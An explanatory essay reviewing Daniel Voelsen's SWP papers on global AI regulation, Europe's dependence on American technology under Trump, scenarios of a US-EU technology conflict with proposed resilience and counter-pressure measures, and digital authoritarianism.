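While states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, Voelsen urged Germany to contribute its own ideas. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024. In *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*, Voelsen (2025) saw it as a compromise in which governments agreed on the goal of regulating important digital developments together but postponed many of the details.

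Voelsen expected the second Trump administration to oppose any binding rules. It wanted to give technology companies as much freedom as possible at home, so he saw no reason for it to accept obligations abroad, and no other state could force it to. He cited the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as early evidence, because the American delegation there refused to support even a non-binding declaration. Britain did not sign either, which he presumed was a concession to Washington.

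Voelsen therefore advised Germany and Europe to assume that there would be no effective global regulation for the foreseeable future. This makes regional and national rules more important, although the United States is also putting pressure on European rules such as the AI Act. The 2018 paper had described AI's early stage of development as a political opportunity for Germany to help shape international rules, but by 2025 Voelsen thought Europe had little room to do so.

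Events up to December 2026 mostly support this forecast. The UN established an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 despite American opposition. This shows that other states can create a global institution without US consent. But the panel assesses evidence and has no power to regulate, so it is consistent with Voelsen's forecast.

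Britain made a more ambitious proposal in November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The position of the United States, a G20 member, is unclear. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A statement of principles seems possible, but binding rules still look unlikely.

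Voelsen's advice is a sensible basis for planning, because Europe would lose little by preparing its own rules if a global agreement later succeeded. Using it as a reason to stop negotiating would be riskier, because the British initiative and the UN panel both give European governments a chance to influence common standards, even if these are not binding at first.

Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Voelsen's 2018 and 2022 papers do not discuss that danger. In them, human control means that people check the results of AI systems and take responsibility for decisions. *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* (2026), which Voelsen wrote with Stella Schade, addresses how AI threatens to promote digital authoritarianism.

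## Europe's dependence on American technology

In 2023 Voelsen thought much would depend on whether Germany could put its digital partnership with the United States on a new basis. By April 2025, a few months into Donald Trump's second term, he saw the United States as a danger to Europe's economy and democracy. *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* explains this change. In a chapter published in 2026, he and Alexandra Paulus considered what Europe could do if the US government used American technology as a weapon.

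### Trump's pact with the technology companies

Voelsen argued that Trump and the heads of the large technology companies had made a pact in which the companies do not criticise the president or his authoritarian ambitions, and in return he regulates them lightly at home and promotes their interests abroad. The 2026 chapter calls the pact "implicit". There is no written agreement, so the argument depends on how both sides have behaved.

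Voelsen began with Trump's early supporters. The investor Peter Thiel backed Trump in 2016 and spent years promoting the career of J. D. Vance, whom Trump later chose as vice-president. Elon Musk helped fund the 2024 campaign and used his platform X to promote it, then received a government role that let him reshape federal agencies. Cryptocurrency companies also helped fund the campaign. Trump had once dismissed cryptocurrency as a gimmick, but after taking office he pardoned the operator of the illegal marketplace Silk Road and announced a state cryptocurrency reserve.

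Other executives shifted towards Trump after the election. Meta ended its independent fact-checking programme, and media reported that companies paid $1 million each to attend the inauguration. The sum was trivial for them, but Voelsen thought it significant that they showed deference so openly. He knew of no case since then in which these executives had publicly criticised Trump, even over his immigration policy, which conflicts with their interest in hiring skilled foreigners.

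Thiel, Vance and Musk present themselves as libertarians, but Voelsen called their version of libertarianism vulgar. He argued that serious libertarians, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick, understood that individual freedom needs a public order based on rules. Without that understanding, he said, libertarianism amounts to a desire for unlimited power and fits easily with authoritarian politics.

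The companies sought Trump's favour, but fear could explain much of this. Voelsen himself described antitrust law as a threat that Trump holds over Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, while Musk's economic power attracts no comparable scrutiny. The companies' motive matters for Europe because those that are merely afraid might welcome European pressure as an excuse to resist Washington, whereas willing partners would probably side with Trump.

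### The risks for Europe and the advice of 2025

The pact matters abroad because Europe depends on American technology. Voelsen wrote that public administration in much of Europe would be at risk if Microsoft stopped supplying security updates, and that many companies need American cloud services (computing and storage rented over the internet) for their daily work. X, Meta and Google largely set the terms of public debate.

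American officials had already linked technology to security and trade. During the campaign, Vance asked why the United States should protect Europeans through NATO if they regulated companies like X. In January 2025 Trump compared European regulation of American companies to an extra tariff, and in February he ordered agencies to investigate "unfair" treatment of these companies, naming the EU. Voelsen feared that Washington would demand the repeal of many European rules, or at least an exemption for American companies.

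He expected serious damage if Europe gave in. Without antitrust enforcement, American companies could extend their dominance and leave European competitors little room to grow. Without rules for online platforms, he expected authoritarian and right-wing populist ideas to spread further. If Washington also pushed companies to weaken encryption, it would endanger fundamental rights.

Voelsen advised the EU to keep its digital rules and accept a long conflict. Trump might respond with higher tariffs or less security cooperation, so governments would need to agree that the rules were worth that risk. In the long run, Europe could become more independent by funding research, using public contracts and applying its data protection law uniformly. But Europe was divided. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was considering Starlink instead of the EU's planned satellite network IRIS², and EU governments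 disagreed about whether to preserve reliable encryption.

Voelsen argued that Germany would have to do more alone if Europe could not act together. He recommended stronger domestic capabilities and more varied suppliers of hardware and software, but rejected national self-sufficiency as a goal. In his view, the most urgent task was to secure public administration, networks, digital identities and the online spaces on which democratic debate depends, so that the US government could not use them as leverage.

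He compared this programme to Germany's exit from nuclear power or its move away from Russian gas in its scale, domestic resistance and extra short-term costs. The two examples also suggest that timing matters, since Germany planned its nuclear exit over many years but had to replace Russian gas quickly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Software may be harder to replace than gas, because an organisation has to move its data, adapt other programs and retrain its staff.

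### Two scenarios of a technology conflict

The chapter with Paulus appeared in German in January 2026 and in English that March, in Lippert and Mair's *With, Without, Against Washington*, an SWP collection on Europe's relations with the United States. It drew on two workshops at SWP in 2025. Paulus and Voelsen cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use the term "weaponised interdependence" for the way global economic networks let some states coerce others. This concept is close to Voelsen's earlier concern about gatekeepers in the internet's infrastructure.

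Washington was already pressing the EU to stop enforcing the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers content on online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which limits the market power of the largest platforms). In both scenarios, Washington goes further.

In the first scenario, the United States pressures Europe covertly. Trump and Vladimir Putin negotiate a "peace treaty" for Ukraine between themselves, and Washington demands that European troops secure it. It also demands Greenland for a symbolic price. The EU refuses. Over the following weeks, several German authorities lose access to their office software, and carmakers cut production because their cloud services are failing. A disinformation campaign blames the German government. Washington makes no public comment, but its diplomats threaten further restrictions unless Germany persuades other EU states to comply.

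The second scenario is an open confrontation. Europe is already in a financial crisis when a leaked chat shows senior European Commission staff calling Trump "vain, insecure and simply stupid". American companies withhold software updates, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, exploits the unpatched security flaws to disrupt EU institutions. European companies face limits on their use of American cloud services, especially for AI. The US Department of Commerce takes back control of ICANN. An American company takes over Greenland's .gl domain, and the Greenlandic government's websites disappear from the internet.

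Paulus and Voelsen write that the probability of open confrontation "appears low", although they no longer rule it out. They don't estimate how likely the covert scenario is and say only that it has become possible to use Europe's dependence in this way.

The scenarios are most useful for testing preparedness. A ministry can check whether its staff could still pay benefits or issue passports without cloud software, and a carmaker can find out how long it could keep production running. The scenarios cannot show how likely a conflict is. Each added detail, such as the leaked chat or the French financial crisis, makes the story more vivid but that exact sequence of events less probable.

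Both scenarios depend heavily on the unexamined assumption that American companies would act against their own customers. A company risks little by staying silent about Trump's domestic policy, but cutting off German ministries would lose it contracts and give every foreign customer a reason to leave. That would hurt it in the markets Trump has promised to help it win. A company might therefore resist, or comply only under a legal order. Covert pressure would be especially hard to organise, since customers would demand an explanation and many employees would know the cause.

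Parts of the scenarios resemble real events. Trump openly threatened to annex Greenland, as Sascha Lohmann and Johannes Thimm note in another chapter of the Lippert and Mair collection. In August 2026, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* cited threats involving Starlink and blocks on AI as evidence that digital dependence endangers national security. These examples make the basic concern more credible, but they are much narrower than a coordinated attack on ministries, industry and public debate.

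### Resilience

Paulus and Voelsen divide their short-term advice into measures that would help Europe withstand a crisis and measures that would put pressure on Washington. The first group is meant to keep governments working while Europe is still dependent:

- **Security budgets.** Every level of public administration should have enough money for cyber-security to remain protected if updates stop and many systems become vulnerable.
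- **Offline fallbacks.** Authorities should plan and practise ways of working without digital systems.
- **Platform monitoring.** The European Commission should watch the large American platforms closely, so that it can quickly punish violations or exclude a platform from the market.
- **ICANN's seat.** Germany should push for ICANN to move from California to a place outside American jurisdiction.

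Security budgets and offline fallbacks, such as paper procedures, are the easiest measures to justify because they would also help after a criminal cyberattack, a faulty update or a power failure. But money cannot buy a missing update for software that only its American maker can change, and paper procedures would handle far fewer cases than a working computer system.

Platform monitoring carries a political risk. The Trump administration treats action against disinformation as censorship, and a European government that restricts a platform during an election could face the same accusation at home. The Commission would need to publish its evidence and be able to defend it in court.

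Another difficulty is that trying to move ICANN could itself prompt Washington to intervene. In 2025 Voelsen warned that other states might leave the common address system if Washington took control of it, and he suggested exploring cooperation with the state of California. The 2026 proposal to move the organisation is more ambitious.

### Pressure on Washington

For the second group, Paulus and Voelsen mostly point to existing policies that Europe could extend.

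| Possible measure | Existing example cited |
|---|---|
| Recruit skilled technology workers, including from the United States | The EU's "Choose Europe for Science" initiative |
| Restrict American entertainment companies' access to the European market, or ban their services altogether | EU sanctions against the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik |
| End contracts with American technology companies | The German state of Schleswig-Holstein's switch from Microsoft to open-source software |
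| Introduce a European tax on digital services | Digital taxes in individual member states |
| Nationalise the European operations of American companies, such as data centres | Dutch use of special powers against the Chinese-owned chip company Nexperia |
| Control exports that American supply chains need, such as equipment for making semiconductors | None |

The measures differ greatly in severity. Recruitment is worthwhile even without a conflict, and a digital tax would raise money. Bans on entertainment services would affect millions of European customers. The ban on RT and Sputnik is a weak precedent for them because those outlets are Russian state media, while American streaming services are private businesses.

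Paulus and Voelsen reserve nationalisation for an open confrontation. The German version, which SWP published first, instead proposes trusteeship, in which an outside administrator would run the data centres. This would be easier to reverse because the companies would remain the owners. In either case, Europe would gain buildings and machines that still depend on American software and technical support. The threat might help in negotiations, but carrying it out would not give Europe an independent cloud.

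Export controls look more promising because American chip production depends on some European equipment, and a new supplier would take years to develop. However, the European manufacturers would lose sales, and their home governments would have to accept the damage.

Europe may have more power than the scenarios suggest. Companies adapt their terms of business to European rules because they want access to the single market, as SWP (2022) explained in a paper on the EU's digital sovereignty. Some lobby other governments to adopt similar laws, since one set of rules is easier to follow than many. American companies therefore have a strong commercial incentive to avoid a conflict with the EU, and Paulus and Voelsen want to use that incentive to make the pact with Trump less attractive.

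But market power works best in business disputes. The EU temporarily refrained from imposing counter-tariffs on the United States, which Lohmann and Thimm attribute in their chapter to the fear that Washington would stop helping Ukraine. The same fear could keep Europe from using a digital tax or export controls, even if either would hurt American companies. Lippert and Mair expect Europe to need five to ten years to reduce its dependence and to negotiate from a weaker position until then, above all on security.

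Paulus and Voelsen accept that Washington would probably see their measures as an affront and that the conflict could get worse. They think this makes it all the more important to prepare the measures in advance and fund them adequately. This is a reasonable answer for resilience, which helps Europe withstand retaliation. It is less convincing for counter-pressure, because a government can be prepared and still not know when to act, which demands to make or how to end the dispute. If it announced a severe measure and then withdrew it under pressure, it would reveal its weakness.

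### The dependency dividend

The chapter ends with the "dependency dividend", the money Europe saves by relying on American technology instead of developing its own. European governments and companies have long bought products that were already available, because the global division of labour made this efficient. Paulus and Voelsen want policymakers to consider whether this is still a good deal.

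They do not estimate the dividend, but it can be weighed against the expected loss from a cut-off. If, to use invented figures, dependence saved Europe €10 billion a year and a cut-off would cost €200 billion, the savings would exceed the expected loss as long as the risk of a cut-off stayed below 5 percent a year. Nobody knows this risk, and it may change with each American election.

The calculation also leaves out losses that occur without any cut-off, such as when a government weakens its own rules because it fears one. Leaving an American supplier can also sometimes save money. Paulus and Voelsen cite a press report that Schleswig-Holstein is saving millions with open-source software. The dividend therefore has to be calculated separately for each product, and Europe could begin where switching is cheap.

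Their long-term proposals are broader and include a European database of software weaknesses, investment in undersea cables and in power for AI data centres, support for open-source projects and start-ups, partnerships with countries such as Japan, and public contracts that favour European suppliers. All would reduce American leverage, but they are expensive and slow.

### Objections to the case for sovereignty

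One objection to Voelsen's argument is that it blurs the difference between American and Chinese technology power. In 2025 he called China's TikTok no less problematic than its American competitors, and said that pressure from Washington adds to Beijing's older efforts to undermine European digital policy. But American companies can challenge their government in court, journalists can investigate it and voters can replace it. None of these protections is comparably strong in China, so European governments have good reason to be more suspicious of Chinese suppliers.

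However, these protections have weakened. Lohmann and Thimm see signs that the United States is sliding into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections continue but the government bends the rules in its favour. Europe also depends far more on American than on Chinese technology in areas such as cloud services and software. The American government can therefore pose the greater practical risk even if it is less hostile than China's, because it could do more damage. This argument does not require the two countries to be equivalent, and Voelsen's case would be stronger if he distinguished their intentions from their capabilities.

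Other criticism concerns what sovereignty programmes can achieve. In *EU-Binnenmarkt und Online-Plattformen*, Heidebrecht and Tokarski (2026) recommend an independent European digital regulator to overcome weak national enforcement. They add that rules alone are insufficient and that Europe needs an industrial and competition policy to help its technology companies grow. Voelsen also wants investment, but their argument raises a problem for his emphasis on defending existing rules, because the EU could enforce every rule and still lack alternative suppliers if European companies remain small.

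Subsidies may lead governments to spend heavily on products that few people want, or to protect local companies that charge more for worse services. Preferring European suppliers can also replace an American monopoly with a European one. Open-source software and common technical standards reduce this danger by making it easier for customers to change supplier, so they are a better first investment than a single state-backed company.

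Voelsen worried that Washington might push companies to weaken encryption, but he also pointed out that EU governments were considering rules that could undermine it. Moving data from an American to a European provider protects users from the US government but still leaves them exposed to European governments.

Even the EU is too small to produce every important technology itself. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung argues that Europe should develop common standards for digital sovereignty with middle powers and partners in the Global South. Paulus and Voelsen also favour partnerships but say much less about poorer countries. These countries may be reluctant to join if European sovereignty means that they replace an American supplier with a European one without gaining more control themselves.

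### Digital technology and democratic erosion

In his latest work, Voelsen looks beyond Europe to the international trade in tools of political control. He and Stella Schade wrote a chapter on it for Adar and Asseburg's *Demokratieabbau ohne Grenzen?*, an SWP study published on 10 November 2026. The study examines how elected leaders who dismantle democracy at home cooperate with each other, with established autocracies and with mainstream politicians.

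Schade and Voelsen cover three uses of technology in digital authoritarianism: surveillance, censorship and the manipulation of public debate. They consider the main exporting states and their customers, and discuss Israel, China and the United States as cases of deliberate support and cooperation. They also count inaction as a form of support, which raises the question of whether governments that could intervene but don't are also responsible. The chapter came out less than a month after their paper on AI and digital authoritarianism.

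The 2025 pact argument was about American companies and their government acting against European rules. In the November chapter, the United States is one of several countries whose technology can help leaders elsewhere weaken democracy. Europe is no longer only a possible victim in this account, because its governments can also fail to act.

Adar and Asseburg advise Germany and its EU partners to put protecting liberal democracy ahead of geopolitical and economic interests. This would be particularly difficult for Germany in technology policy because it has close security ties with both Israel and the United States.
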